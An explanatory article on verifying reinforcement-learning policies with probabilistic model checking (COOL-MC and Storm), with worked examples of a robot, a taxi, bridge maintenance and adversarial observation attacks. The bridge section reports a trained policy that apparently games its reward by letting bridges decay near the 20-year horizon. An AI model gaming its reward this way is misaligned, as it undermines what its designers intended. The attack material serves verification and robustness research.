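# Using probabilistic model checking to measure policy robustness and feature reliance

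## How a model checker computes the behaviour of a trained policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program tries out actions, receives rewards and penalties for them, and gradually learns a rule that maps whatever it observes to an action. This rule, called a policy, is now usually a neural network. Researchers have trained policies to drive simulated taxis, dose drugs for simulated sepsis patients and place orders for a modelled blood bank. A policy's average reward is easy to measure, but it does not show how often the taxi runs out of fuel, or how much more often it would do so with a faulty fuel gauge.

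In probabilistic model checking, a person writes the environment as a mathematical model with a finite number of situations and a probability for every change from one to another. They also state the event of interest in a formal language. A program called the model checker then computes how likely the event is. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, date some of the earliest work to the 1980s, when the main aim was to show that randomised algorithms were correct.

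Researchers applied probabilistic model checking to neural networks much later. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool of the same name that connects a trained policy to an existing model checker, Storm. Dennis Gross and various co-authors have since used the tool to measure how much a policy depends on its observations. They compute the probability of an event such as a collision when the policy receives accurate observations, then change the observations and compute the probability again. If it hardly changes, the policy's safety did not depend on that information, at least in that environment and for that event.

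### A robot near an edge

Take a robot that works near an edge. Its position is a single number, the distance to the edge in steps. At 0 the robot has fallen and at 3 it has reached its goal, and in both cases the run is over. At 1 and 2 it still has to act. It starts at 2. The action "careful" moves it one step towards the goal with probability 0.9 and one step towards the edge with probability 0.1. With "fast" the same two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. (Presumably going fast has some advantage, such as saving time, but the model leaves that out.)

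Each possible situation of the robot is a state. One number describes the state here, but most models need several, and each number is a feature. In the taxi model of Gross and colleagues, the features include the taxi's coordinates, its fuel level, and where the passenger is waiting and wants to go. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with states, actions, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

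*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) defines an MDP as a tuple M = (S, s₀, Act, Tr, rew, AP, L). S is the finite set of states, s₀ the start state and Act the set of actions. Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function rew is used in training but not in computing the probability of an event. AP is a set of labels such as "fall", and L assigns these labels to states so that queries can refer to those states.

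The usual way to write such a model down is the PRISM language, which takes its name from another model checker. The robot needs only a few lines:

```
mdp
module robot
  d : [0..3] init 2;
  [careful] (d=1 | d=2) -> 0.9:(d'=d+1) + 0.1:(d'=d-1);
  [fast]    (d=1 | d=2) -> 0.8:(d'=d+1) + 0.2:(d'=d-1);
  [stop]    (d=0 | d=3) -> 1.0:(d'=d);
endmodule
label "fall" = d=0;
label "goal" = d=3;
```

Every command has an action in square brackets, a condition under which the action is available, and a list of outcomes with their probabilities. The apostrophe marks the value of d after the step.

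A policy π is a function from observations to actions. In state s, the policy receives the observation O(s), which may differ from s itself. For a robot with a working sensor, O(s) is s. In the sepsis model, a state is a bare number, and O turns it into 47 clinical measurements. The policies here are memoryless, so the action depends only on the current observation, and deterministic, so the same observation always yields the same action. The robot's policy is to be careful when its sensor reads 1 or less and fast otherwise.

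### From the policy to a Markov chain

The MDP by itself has no single probability of a fall, because that depends on which actions the robot takes. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, only chance is left. What remains is the induced Markov chain, a model in which each state has exactly one distribution over next states:

Tr^π(s, s′) = Tr(s, π(O(s)), s′)

The right-hand side, read from the inside out, starts with the true state s, which produces an observation O(s). The policy π maps this observation to an action. The environment then responds to that action from s, whatever the observation was. For example, a robot that is at 1 but reads 2 will go fast, even though it is only one step from the fall.

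COOL-MC builds this chain directly, without first building the whole MDP. It does so through callback functions: while Storm is constructing the model, it calls the network at each state to get an action. The procedure goes like this:

1. Begin at the start state.
2. Compute the observation for the current state, pass it to the policy and take the action that the policy returns.
3. Look up which states that action can lead to, and add them to the chain with their probabilities. Ignore all other actions.
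4. Move to a successor that the search has not visited yet and repeat from step 2. Skip any state that cannot affect the answer to the question.
5. Stop when no unvisited successor remains.

The search for the robot begins at state 2. The policy chooses "fast" there, which leads to 3 with probability 0.8 and to 1 with probability 0.2. State 3 ends the run. At 1 the policy chooses "careful", which leads back to 2 with probability 0.9 and to 0, the fall, with probability 0.1. State 2 is already in the chain and 0 ends the run, so the construction is complete. The chain contains all four states of the MDP but not the transitions for "fast" at 1 and "careful" at 2.

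COOL-MC treats the network as a black box and needs only its outputs, so the method works for any number of layers and any type of network. Gross and colleagues contrast this with an approach that encodes the policy in linear programs, which limits the architectures that approach can handle. If the network picks an action that the model does not allow in the current state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, as Gross (2026) explains in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*. Storm therefore checks the network together with this rule. The robot's policy needs the rule at 0 and 3, where "stop" is the only action available.

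### Putting the question and solving it

The questions are written in a formal language called probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Its formulas describe paths, which are sequences of states that the chain can go through.

The operator "eventually", written ◇, picks out the paths on which something happens at some point. The formula P≤0.05(◇ fall) means that the robot falls with probability at most 0.05, and the checker returns yes or no. For the query P=?(◇ fall), the checker returns the probability of a fall. Nearly all the numbers in this field come from queries of this second type.

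A path satisfies φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", if ψ holds at some point and φ holds in every state before it. "Eventually" is the special case in which φ is always true. If "close" labels the states at distance 1 from the edge, then P=?(¬close U goal) is the probability that the robot reaches its goal without ever standing right next to the edge. For the example policy this probability is 0.8, because the robot must get from distance 2 to distance 3 on its first move.

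Either operator can also carry a limit on the number of steps. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a study of platelet orders at a blood bank, uses the query P=?(◇≤200 empty) to compute the probability that the stock runs out within 200 steps. The modeller chooses how long a step lasts. In the blood-bank model, each day takes two steps, one for the order and one for the demand, so 200 steps are 100 days. Step limits matter when a process never ends, because a small recurring risk often adds up to near certainty over unlimited time.

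Now for the computation. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that the robot eventually falls when it stands at 1 and at 2. At 0 the probability is 1, because the fall has already happened. At 3 it is 0, because the robot can no longer fall. For the other two states, the probability of a fall is the average of the probabilities at the successors, weighted by how likely each successor is:

x₁ = 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · x₂

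x₂ = 0.2 · x₁ + 0.8 · 0

Putting the first equation into the second gives x₂ = 0.2 · (0.1 + 0.9 · x₂) = 0.02 + 0.18 · x₂. So 0.82 · x₂ = 0.02, and x₂ = 0.0244. Starting from distance 2, the robot falls in about 2.4% of runs. (From distance 1 the figure is 12.2%.)

Storm does the same thing on a larger scale. It first finds the states from which the event is impossible, which takes only a search of the transition graph, and assigns them probability 0. States where the event has already happened get 1. Each remaining state contributes one unknown and one equation. In matrix form the system is x = A·x + b, where x holds the unknown probabilities, A the probabilities of moving between the remaining states, and b the probabilities of moving straight into the event. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) restates the standard theorem that this system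 has exactly one solution, the vector of probabilities. For an "until" query, Storm also assigns 0 to every state that breaks the required condition before the event happens.

### What "exact" means

Papers in this field often call the resulting probabilities exact, mainly to contrast them with estimates from simulation. If the robot ran 10,000 times and we counted the falls, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.0015. Estimating 0.0244 to four decimal places with 95% confidence would take about 37 million runs. This makes simulation poorly suited to measuring a small difference between two small probabilities. Storm instead computes the probability on the whole chain, "up to a small numerical error", as Gross puts it in the paper on weight-space programming.

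Statistical model checking, a branch of the field, uses simulation. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that it works particularly well on Markov chains for questions about a limited period of time. It also does not require storing every state.

*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes two sources of this numerical error. First, computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. The usual format stores 1/10 with an error of about 5 · 10⁻¹⁸, and such errors can accumulate. Second, checkers often solve large systems of equations by value iteration, which starts with 0 for every unknown and applies the equations repeatedly. For the robot's start state, the first four rounds give 0, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.0236, and later rounds approach the true value without ever quite reaching it. After k rounds the value is exactly the probability of a fall within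 k steps, so the same calculation also answers step-bounded queries. The program has to stop at some point. If it stopped as soon as a round left the start state's value unchanged, it would stop after the first round and return 0. Real tools use better rules, but Hensel and colleagues warn that the stopping test in most of them does not guarantee the stated precision.

Storm has remedies for both problems. It can compute upper and lower bounds that converge on the solution, which limits the error, or it can calculate with exact fractions, which gives 1/41 for the robot. Calculating with fractions is slow on large models. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compares floating-point and exact versions of the main algorithms on three sets of benchmarks and recommends a form of value iteration as a sensible default. These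 numerical issues are unlikely to matter much for a probability like 2.4%.

A far more important limitation is that the result is exact only for the model. If the real robot slipped towards the edge with probability 0.25 when going fast, instead of 0.2, its true risk of falling would be 3.2%, about a third higher than the computed figure, and no solver could detect the error. Hensel and colleagues note more generally that transition probabilities are often approximated from data and that the answer depends crucially on them.

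### What the method needs, and how far it reaches

Model checking first requires a written model that specifies every probability. A simulator or a log of past behaviour is not enough, although someone can estimate a model from a log. The number of states must be finite and the actions must be discrete, so a continuous drug dose has to be divided into a few dose levels. The policy must also be memoryless. In the sepsis study, Gross suggests working around this last restriction by adding the relevant history to the state as extra features, though this increases the number of states and transitions. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends the approach to policies that choose their actions at random.

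Each added feature multiplies the number of states, and large models soon exhaust a computer's memory. Building only the part of the model that the policy can reach can help enormously or hardly at all. The first seven rows of the table below come from the 2022 paper by Gross and colleagues, and the last two come from the 2026 studies of the blood bank and of sepsis treatment.

| Model | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Transitions in the MDP | Transitions in the chain |
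|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 89,506 | 377 |
| Crazy Climber (simplified Atari game) | 57,344 | 8,193 | 499,712 | 32,772 |
| James Bond (simplified Atari game) | 172,032 | 159,744 | 3,182,592 | 1,105,920 |
| Collision grid, 10×10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 |
| Collision grid, 11×11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 211,956,692 | 52,433,826 |
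| Collision grid, 12×12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 359,797,152 | 89,198,366 |
| Blood bank | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 20,369,593 | 41,987 |
| Sepsis | 717 | 717 | 112,821 | 35,045 |

The taxi's chain has 252 states, while the MDP has 8,576. The policy mostly determines where the taxi goes, and little besides the next passenger's location is left to chance, so most combinations of position, fuel and passenger never occur. By contrast, the policy rules out no arrangement in the collision grid, which contains two moving obstacles and an agent that sometimes fails to move. The grid's chain has one million states, exactly the number of ways to place three objects on 100 squares (100³), and the counts for the two larger grids fit the same formula. The policy does remove the choice among four actions, which cuts the number of transitions by roughly a factor of four.

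Because of that factor of four, Storm could check the chain for the 10×10 grid on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, although it ran out of memory on the full MDP. COOL-MC took 3,106 seconds to build the chain, and Storm took another 226 to answer the query. The result was about 471, which in the notation of the later papers is the expected number of steps until a collision. The 11×11 grid also worked, but on the 12×12 grid the check failed after COOL-MC had spent almost two hours building the chain.

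A computer with more memory than the 2022 laptop could handle larger chains, since the authors name memory as the only constraint. But the growth is steep, and a faster solver would not help much when most of the time goes into building the chain. Model checkers have handled far bigger chains in other fields. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10¹⁰ states, which was possible because the model was regular enough to be stored in compressed form. A tool that has to query a neural network at one state after another cannot easily use such regularity.

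### Changing what the policy sees

Every measurement of robustness or feature reliance follows the same procedure. The environment stays the same, the policy receives an altered observation, and the checker evaluates the same query again. *COOL-MC* (2026), a bridge maintenance study that shares the tool's name, uses this procedure to test a policy on coarser inspection grades. The tool rebuilds the chain on the original MDP before repeating the query, because the policy takes different actions when its observations are altered and can reach states it never visits with correct ones.

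The problem the checker has to solve depends on the kind of change. A fixed change, such as a gauge that always shows 6 for any value from 6 to 10, replaces O(s) with another definite observation. The policy still chooses one action per state, so the result is another Markov chain, for which the checker computes a new probability. Feature remapping works this way, as does feature pruning, which cuts an input out of the network.

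A random error also leads to a Markov chain. If the sensor shows observation o with probability P(o | s) when the true state is s, the new transition probabilities are averages over the possible readings:

Tr′(s, s′) = Σₒ P(o | s) · Tr(s, π(o), s′)

This assumes that errors at different steps are independent. To model a sensor that breaks and stays broken, the modeller must add a feature to the state that records the breakage.

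In the third case, we know how large each error can get but not how likely it is. This naturally describes an attacker, or a sensor too coarse to tell certain values apart. Each state then has a set of possible observations, and therefore a set of actions that the policy might take. (A policy that allows several actions in a state is called permissive.) With more than one action per state, the model is an MDP again, so the checker returns a minimum and a maximum probability instead of a single one.

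Suppose the robot's reading can be off by one in either direction. At distance 1 it may read 2 and go fast, and at distance 2 it may read 1 and be careful, so both actions are possible at both distances. Gross points out that memoryless deterministic policies are enough to attain the extremes for queries like these, which leaves only four combinations to try. The fall probability is 0.0244 with correct readings. It is lowest, at 0.0110, if the robot is always careful, and highest, at 0.0476, if it always goes fast. Each extreme differs from the original policy in a single state, but going fast at distance 1 nearly doubles the risk, while being careful at distance 2 more than halves it. The number of changed actions therefore doesn't show how the risk changes.

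The maximum guarantees that no error of that size can push the risk above 4.8%, however the readings go wrong. But it can be too pessimistic an estimate for a worn-out sensor. In a larger model, the worst case may require a different misreading in every state, each chosen with full knowledge of the system's true state, as an attacker might choose them.

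## Coarser sensors: a taxi's fuel gauge and bridge inspection grades

A coarse sensor gives the same reading for several different true values. For instance, a fuel gauge with only three marks shows "full" for both a full tank and a nearly full one. If a trained policy stays just as safe with that gauge, its owner can buy the cheaper part. COOL-MC has two methods for testing this. Feature remapping returns one probability, but it requires knowing exactly what the coarse sensor shows. If we only know which values the sensor confuses, we can use feature abstraction, which returns a range.

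### Remapping and abstraction

Both methods split the state into two parts, s = (q, i). Here i is the value of the feature in question, such as the fuel level, and q is everything else. In the 2022 paper on the tool, Gross and colleagues define remapping through a function μ that replaces each value of the feature with another value of the same feature. The altered policy τ is

τ(q, i) = π(q, μ(i))

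The network is unchanged but receives μ(i) in place of i. If μ maps each group of values to one representative, the method is also called feature lumping. The documentation of *MC PIA*, a version of COOL-MC with added robustness checks, describes a shortcut in which the user lists a few values, such as 0, 2 and 10, and the tool replaces every other value with the closest one listed.

The robot from the previous section is careful at distance 1 from the edge and fast at distance 2. Suppose its gauge shows 1 as 2. Then μ(1) = μ(2) = 2, the robot goes fast at both distances, and its probability of falling rises from 0.0244 to 0.0476. If the gauge shows 2 as 1 instead, the robot is always careful, and the probability drops to 0.0110. The two gauges are equally coarse, since each shows the same value for 1 and 2, but they move the risk in opposite directions. The effect of a sensor therefore depends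 on the value it displays for each group as well as on how coarse it is.

Feature abstraction is for cases where nobody knows that value. The user divides the feature's values into groups, and the policy may take any action that it would take for some value in the same group:

τ(q, i) = { π(q, k) : k is in the same group as i }

The result is a set of actions, so τ is a permissive policy and Storm returns a minimum and a maximum. Grouping the robot's values 1 and 2 gives the same range, 0.0110 to 0.0476, as a reading that can be off by one.

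Permissive policies come from research on designing controllers. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) wanted controllers that could keep working if an action became unavailable while the system was running. In one of their examples, a robot has to reach its goal in at most 5 moves on average. Going south first takes 3.5 moves, and going east and then south takes 5. A permissive controller can offer both directions at the start, and the limit holds whichever one the robot takes. Dräger and colleagues choose the sets of actions so that a guarantee holds, whereas in COOL-MC the grouping and the trained network determine the sets, and Storm computes the guarantee that still holds.

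### Why the range can be too wide

In the robot example, a gauge that someone could build produces each end of the range. A gauge that always shows 1 gives the minimum, and one that always shows 2 gives the maximum. This is a coincidence, and a small change to the example can make it untrue.

Suppose a strong wind blows at distance 2, and a careful robot spends longer in it. Being careful there now means a step towards the edge with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, while everything else stays the same. A gauge that shows 2 at both distances still gives a fall probability of 0.0476, and one that shows 1 at both gives 0.0411. But the range from feature abstraction is 0.0244 to 0.0789. The upper end belongs to a robot that goes fast at 1 and is careful at 2, which would require a gauge that swaps the two readings. Such a gauge can tell the distances apart perfectly well and only labels them wrongly,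 so it isn't coarse at all. (The lower end belongs to the accurate gauge.)

This happens because the checker, as before, chooses each misreading based on the full true state. A taxi's gauge might then show 8 in one street and 10 in the next with the same amount of fuel in the tank. The range is still a valid guarantee, because every real coarse gauge gives a result inside it, but it may describe any of them poorly.

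Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, use the game Mastermind, where a player guesses a secret code, to show why an analysis must limit a policy to what it can observe. If the analysis lets the player see the code, the player wins trivially and the result is useless. They work with partially observable MDPs, where a policy can use only the observations it has received, not the state itself. In one example with nine states, a policy that knows the state reaches the target with certainty, while the best memoryless policy restricted to observations reaches it with probability 0.57. Remembering earlier observations raises this to at least 0.65, but no policy restricted to observations achieves 0.7.

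The gap can also be tiny. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial for the model checker, uses a board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. In one variant, somebody secretly takes some of the fruit before the game begins. With the best strategy, players who know how much fruit is left on each tree win with probability 0.66574, and players who don't know win with probability 0.65986. Both works compare the best possible policies, whereas feature abstraction is limited to the actions of one trained network, but the gap has the same cause. Its size depends on the model, and there is no obvious way to guess it in advance.

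A trained policy without memory is easier to analyse than the cases Bork and colleagues study, where finding the exact optimum is undecidable in general. If a gauge always shows the same value for 8, 9 and 10, and that value is one of the three, there are only three possible gauges. Three runs of feature remapping cover them all, and the highest of the three probabilities is the exact worst case for a gauge of this type. With more groups, the number of combinations grows quickly, and the range from feature abstraction may be the only result that is practical to compute.

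### The taxi's fuel gauge

The taxi has to complete two jobs on a grid without running out of fuel, and its tank holds 10 units. Gross and colleagues trained two networks of the same size to control it, policy B for 37,000 episodes and policy C for 60,000. The training penalty depends on the taxi's distance from its passenger or destination but not on its fuel, so there is good reason to check fuel separately. With the normal tank and an accurate gauge, policy C runs out of fuel with probability 0 and finishes both jobs with probability 1.

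In their first experiment, Gross and colleagues vary the capacity of the taxi's fuel tank from 4 to 10 units and compute both probabilities for the same two policies at each size. This changes the environment, but each policy still receives the true fuel level.

In the second experiment, the tank again holds 10 units, but the gauge reading is capped. With a cap of 6, the policy receives 6 when the true level is from 6 to 10, and the true level when it is below 6. Gross and colleagues call this a virtual tank and suggest that a manufacturer might want one to save on design or hardware costs. The third experiment combines the two changes, using one fixed cap with tanks of different sizes.

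Some of the results follow from the definitions. A gauge with a cap of 10 is an accurate gauge, so policy C must get its original 0 and 1 there. A cap of 6 has no effect on a tank that holds only 5 units. The third experiment must therefore match the first for every tank no larger than the cap, and only its results for larger tanks can show the combined effect of the two changes.

A capped gauge could make the taxi waste fuel, even though it never shows more fuel than there is. If every move burns some fuel, an accurate gauge gives a memoryless policy a new observation after each one. With a reading stuck at 6, the taxi might drive north from one square and back south from the next, again and again, until the level drops to 5 and half the tank is gone. It is hard to tell whether a particular network does this by looking at it, but the loop would be part of the Markov chain that COOL-MC builds,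 and Storm would account for its effects.

Gross and colleagues also apply feature abstraction to the fuel gauge, for the case where the deployed taxi lacks an exact sensor. They group all fuel levels from a chosen starting level up to 10, and vary that starting level. A start of 8 groups levels 8, 9 and 10, while a start of 4 groups all seven levels from 4 to 10. They report that the minimum and maximum probabilities move closer together as the starting level rises. The range could not have widened, because a smaller group allows fewer actions and the larger group already permitted every policy that the smaller one permits. At a start of 10, the group has a single member and the range shrinks to one probability.

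For policy C, one end of each range is known beforehand. The true fuel level is always in its own group, so the permitted policies include the original. The minimum probability of running out of fuel is therefore 0 for every grouping, and the maximum probability of finishing both jobs is 1. Only the maximum probability of running out and the minimum probability of finishing give information about the gauge. The capped gauge's results also lie within the range for the matching group, since always showing 6 for levels 6 to 10 is one of the possible misreadings.

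These experiments demonstrated a tool in the paper that introduced it. They involve two networks and a small grid, and they don't depend on how a real taxi burns fuel. The 2026 study of bridge maintenance applies the same remapping to a problem closer to practice and compares this method with another way of measuring what a policy relies on.

### Three bridges and a budget

In the United States, inspectors give bridges a condition grade from 0 to 9. A 9 is excellent, and in Gross's model a 0 means that the bridge has failed. The model contains three bridges over the same river and runs for 20 years. Each bridge starts with a grade of 7, 8 or 9, with equal probability. Every year the policy chooses one of four options for each bridge: do nothing (free), minor maintenance (1 budget unit), major maintenance (2 units) or replacement (4 units). The budget is 10 units every four years, and unspent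 money does not carry over. Without maintenance, a bridge loses at most one grade a year, and the loss becomes more likely as its condition gets worse.

The policy receives seven features: the three grades, the remaining budget, the year, the year within the four-year budget cycle, and a flag that marks whether the model has drawn the starting grades yet. In training, it earned a reward for every year in which no bridge failed, with a deduction for the money it spent.

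Storm computes a 3.55% probability that at least one bridge fails within the 20 years under the trained policy. On the full MDP, the best possible policy has a failure probability of zero. Gross describes the trained policy as slightly above the minimum, but about one network in 28 loses a bridge that better decisions would have saved. The probability that some bridge drops to grade 2 or lower is 11.9%.

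The policy's most common decision, made in about a third of all states, is minor maintenance for bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance for bridge 3. Gross found no state in which it chooses to leave all three bridges alone, and concludes that it always does some maintenance. This may not be quite right, because when the network picks repairs that the budget doesn't cover, the alphabetical fallback rule replaces them with doing nothing on any bridge. Some of the failures could come from this rule.

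Gross took the probabilities of losing a grade from published values for stay cables for grades 4 to 7 and made up the rest. The absolute figures are therefore a poor guide to real bridges, and he warns against reading anything into them. The comparison between an accurate grade and a coarse one is less affected because both use the same model, but a different rate of decay could change it too.

### Three bins for bridge 1

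To test how much the policy depends on precise grades, Gross remapped the condition of bridge 1 to three values. Grades 0 to 3 become 2, grades 4 to 6 become 5, and grades 7 to 9 become 7. The other two bridges keep their exact grades.

With the coarser grade, the policy's failure probability falls from 0.03547 to 0.03542, or about one fewer failure in 20,000 networks. Storm's default precision is one in a million, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, so the difference is probably more than a rounding error. Detecting it by simulation would take about 100 million runs of each version.

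The two numbers differ, so the remapping must change the policy's action in at least some states, but the effects either are small or cancel out. Gross concludes that a rough classification is enough for bridge 1 and suggests that the whole ten-grade scale could safely shrink to three or five levels. The experiment only weakly supports that suggestion, because it covers one binning of one bridge, for one trained policy and one event. An agency that switched to a three-grade scale would presumably use it for all its bridges, and errors that are harmless for one bridge might cause problems when they affect three at once.

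The value that the policy receives for each bin also matters, as it did with the robot's two gauges. There are 36 ways to choose values for these three bins (four options for the lowest and three for each of the others), and Gross tested one. In his version, a standing bridge's grade is never off by more than two, and it is off by two only when a 9 appears as a 7, which makes the bridge look worse than it is. Real inspections can be further off. Gross notes that trained inspectors sometimes disagree by several grades about the same component. Their errors also vary from one inspection to the next, while binning always changes a given grade in the same way.

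Binning also keeps most of the information. The policy's input still shows whether bridge 1 is in good, middling or bad shape, and that may be all the policy used. The result therefore doesn't show that the policy makes no use of bridge 1's condition. Testing that would require giving the policy the same grade for every condition, or removing the input from the network, as feature pruning does.

### Saliency gives a different picture

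Gross also measured which features the policy's output is most sensitive to. For each possible decision the network computes a number, and the policy takes the decision with the highest one. The saliency of a feature is the size of the gradient of this output with respect to that input:

saliency of fᵢ at observation o = |∂π(o) / ∂fᵢ|

(Here π(o) has to mean the network's numerical output, since a chosen action has no gradient.) A saliency of 2 means that a tiny change in the input moves the output about twice as much. Gross averaged it over all 22,394 states in the chain:

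| Feature | Mean saliency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2.530 | 7.909 |
| Year within the budget cycle | 2.410 | 5.013 |
| Condition of bridge 1 | 2.089 | 2.265 |
| Remaining budget | 1.457 | 1.108 |
| Condition of bridge 2 | 1.278 | 2.102 |
| Condition of bridge 3 | 0.882 | 1.138 |
| Starting flag | 0.636 | 0.725 |

Among the three conditions, bridge 1's ranks first by a wide margin, yet Gross made this grade coarser with almost no effect on safety.

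The two results are compatible because a gradient describes how the output responds to a very small change in the input, and a small change in the output often leaves the decision the same. Suppose the robot's network computes a single score from the distance d, and the robot goes fast whenever the score is positive. If the score is 10 · (d − 1.5), the saliency is 10 at every distance. If the score is tanh(20 · (d − 1.5)), an S-shaped curve that levels off on both sides, the saliency at distances 1 and 2 is less than a millionth. With either network, the robot is careful at distance 1 and fast at distance 2. The two networks therefore give the same policy, with the same probability of falling under every possible remapping, despite their very different saliencies.

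Even when a decision does change, it may not matter much. Choosing minor instead of major maintenance for a bridge at grade 8 will rarely determine whether it survives the 20 years. The averages in the table also count every state equally, however unlikely the policy is to reach it, whereas the failure probability weights each state by how often it comes up. The standard deviation for the year is three times its mean, so the year probably ranks first largely because of a fairly small number of states with very steep gradients.

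The starting flag, in the last row of the table, changes once at the very beginning and then stays the same, so it can't help the policy tell later states apart. Gross takes the flag's last place as confirmation that it plays no role, but its saliency is 0.636, more than 70% of the figure for the condition of bridge 3. The gradient measures what would happen if the flag changed, even though after the start it never changes again.

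Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already raised doubts about saliency maps in reinforcement learning, which highlight the parts of the screen to which a game-playing network is sensitive. They found that the explanations people drew from these maps were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They tested such explanations by changing the game and observing whether the network behaved as predicted, and concluded that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining. Remapping a feature and checking the policy again is a similar test that also computes the consequences of the change.

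### When one bridge is in poor condition

A sensible policy should respond most to whichever bridge is in the worst shape. Gross checked this by averaging the saliency only over states in which one bridge has a grade of 3 or lower and the other two have at least a 5:

| Bridge in poor condition | States | Highest saliency | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge 1 | 2,151 | Condition of bridge 1 (2.741) | Year (1.713) | Budget (1.492) |
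| Bridge 2 | 2,636 | Condition of bridge 1 (1.433) | Budget (1.161) | Condition of bridge 2 (1.112) |
| Bridge 3 | 1,796 | Year within the cycle (4.026) | Year (3.059) | Condition of bridge 1 (1.624) |

When bridge 2 is the one in bad condition, the output is still more sensitive to the condition of bridge 1. When bridge 3 is the one in bad condition, its own condition ranks only sixth in sensitivity, at 1.227. Gross calls this a structural bias towards bridge 1 and a possible gap in the policy's coverage of bridge 3. He recommends either a reward that penalises neglect of the worst bridge or a network designed to treat all three alike.

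The low sensitivity to bridge 3's grade may have a more harmless explanation. The policy's most common decision already includes major maintenance for bridge 3. If bridge 3 routinely gets expensive repairs, the policy has less need to react to its grade. Saliency can't settle which explanation is right, but model checking could. The 3.55% failure figure covers all three bridges together. The query P=?(◇ cond_b3 = 0) gives the probability that bridge 3 fails, and comparing it with the same query for the other two would show whether the low sensitivity leads to more failures.

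### Showing the policy the wrong year

The two features with the highest saliency both concern time, and Gross tested each by remapping. For the year within the budget cycle, he fixed the reading at each of its four values in turn and computed the probability that the policy ever uses up its budget. This probability ranges from 1.4 in ten million, when the policy always receives the first year of the cycle, to 4.9 in a million, when it always receives the third. The difference is 34-fold, but even the highest probability is far too small to matter in practice. He did not use this remapping to test the risk of a bridge failing.

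Changing the year had a much larger effect. Gross always gave the policy a year from the last budget cycle, 16 to 19, with the correct position within the cycle. The failure probability more than doubled, from 0.0355 to 0.07535. However, this is a far bigger distortion than the three bins for bridge 1, because the reading is off by 16 years in the first year. The two results therefore don't show which feature is more important in general.

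Gross interprets the increase as a form of reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way its designer did not intend. The model ends after 20 years, so a bridge that would fail in year 21 doesn't reduce the policy's reward, and the policy can save money by letting the bridges decay towards the end. Gross also mentions briefly that the other budget cycles gave the same result as the baseline. Those should have done damage too if the network handled any false year badly because such combinations of features were rare in training. In a normal run the policy presumably neglects the bridges just as much from year 16 on, but most of them don't have enough time left to fail before the model stops.

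## Deliberate attacks on what the policy sees

Feature abstraction often gives too wide a range for a worn-out fuel gauge, because the checker picks each misreading using the full true state. But an attacker who has broken into the taxi's sensor system could choose false readings that way. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) extended COOL-MC to compute how much such an attacker can change the probability of a particular event.

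### What the attacker can do

The attacker in their model wants to raise or lower the probability of one query, for instance to cause a collision. The attacker knows the MDP and the network's weights, sees the true state at every step, and can change the observation before the policy receives it. The attacker cannot change the environment itself, so a taxi with 8 units of fuel still has 8 units whatever the gauge shows. The attack uses the weights only to compute gradients, and Gross and colleagues point out that a different attack could replace this one.

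Formally, an attack is a function δ that maps the true state s to a false state δ(s). It is ε-bounded if no feature changes by more than ε:

‖δ(s) − s‖∞ = maxᵢ |δ(s)ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε

The expression on the left is the maximum norm. All features in these models are integers, so ε is an integer too. The taxi's observation has ten features, and an attack has size 1 whether it changes one of them by 1 or all ten by 1. A change of 1 also counts the same whether it moves the taxi by one square, adds a tenth of a tank, or flips a yes/no flag.

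To choose the false state, Gross and colleagues use the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2015. It starts from the loss J(θ, s, a), where θ stands for the network's weights and a = π(s) is the action the policy would normally take. The loss is high when the network's output fits action a badly. The attack moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

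δ(s) = s + ε · sign(∇ₛ J(θ, s, a))

The version for a single feature fᵢ replaces its value by fᵢ + ε · sign(∂J/∂fᵢ) and leaves all the others alone.

Suppose again that the network of the robot near the edge computes the score 10 · (d − 1.5), and that the robot goes fast whenever the score is positive. At distance 1 the robot is careful. A higher reading favors going fast, so the attack with ε = 1 raises the reading to 2, and the robot goes fast. At distance 2 the attack lowers the reading to 1, and the robot is careful. With both actions changed, the fall probabilities satisfy x₁ = 0.2 + 0.8 · x₂ and x₂ = 0.1 · x₁, which gives x₂ = 0.0217. Without the attack, x₂ was 0.0244, so the attack makes the robot slightly safer.

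This can happen because the gradient method is designed only to change the network's next decision. It does not take into account whether the new decision leads towards the event or away from it.

### Property impact

COOL-MC can work out those consequences. Gross and colleagues define the property impact of a feature as the absolute difference between the probability with accurate observations and the probability under the one-feature attack. The algorithm has four steps:

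1. Build the induced Markov chain with accurate observations and compute the probability r.
2. Build the chain again. At each state that the search reaches, compute the attacked observation, pass it to the policy, and follow the resulting action from the true state.
3. Compute the probability r_adv of the same event on the new chain.
4. Return |r − r_adv|.

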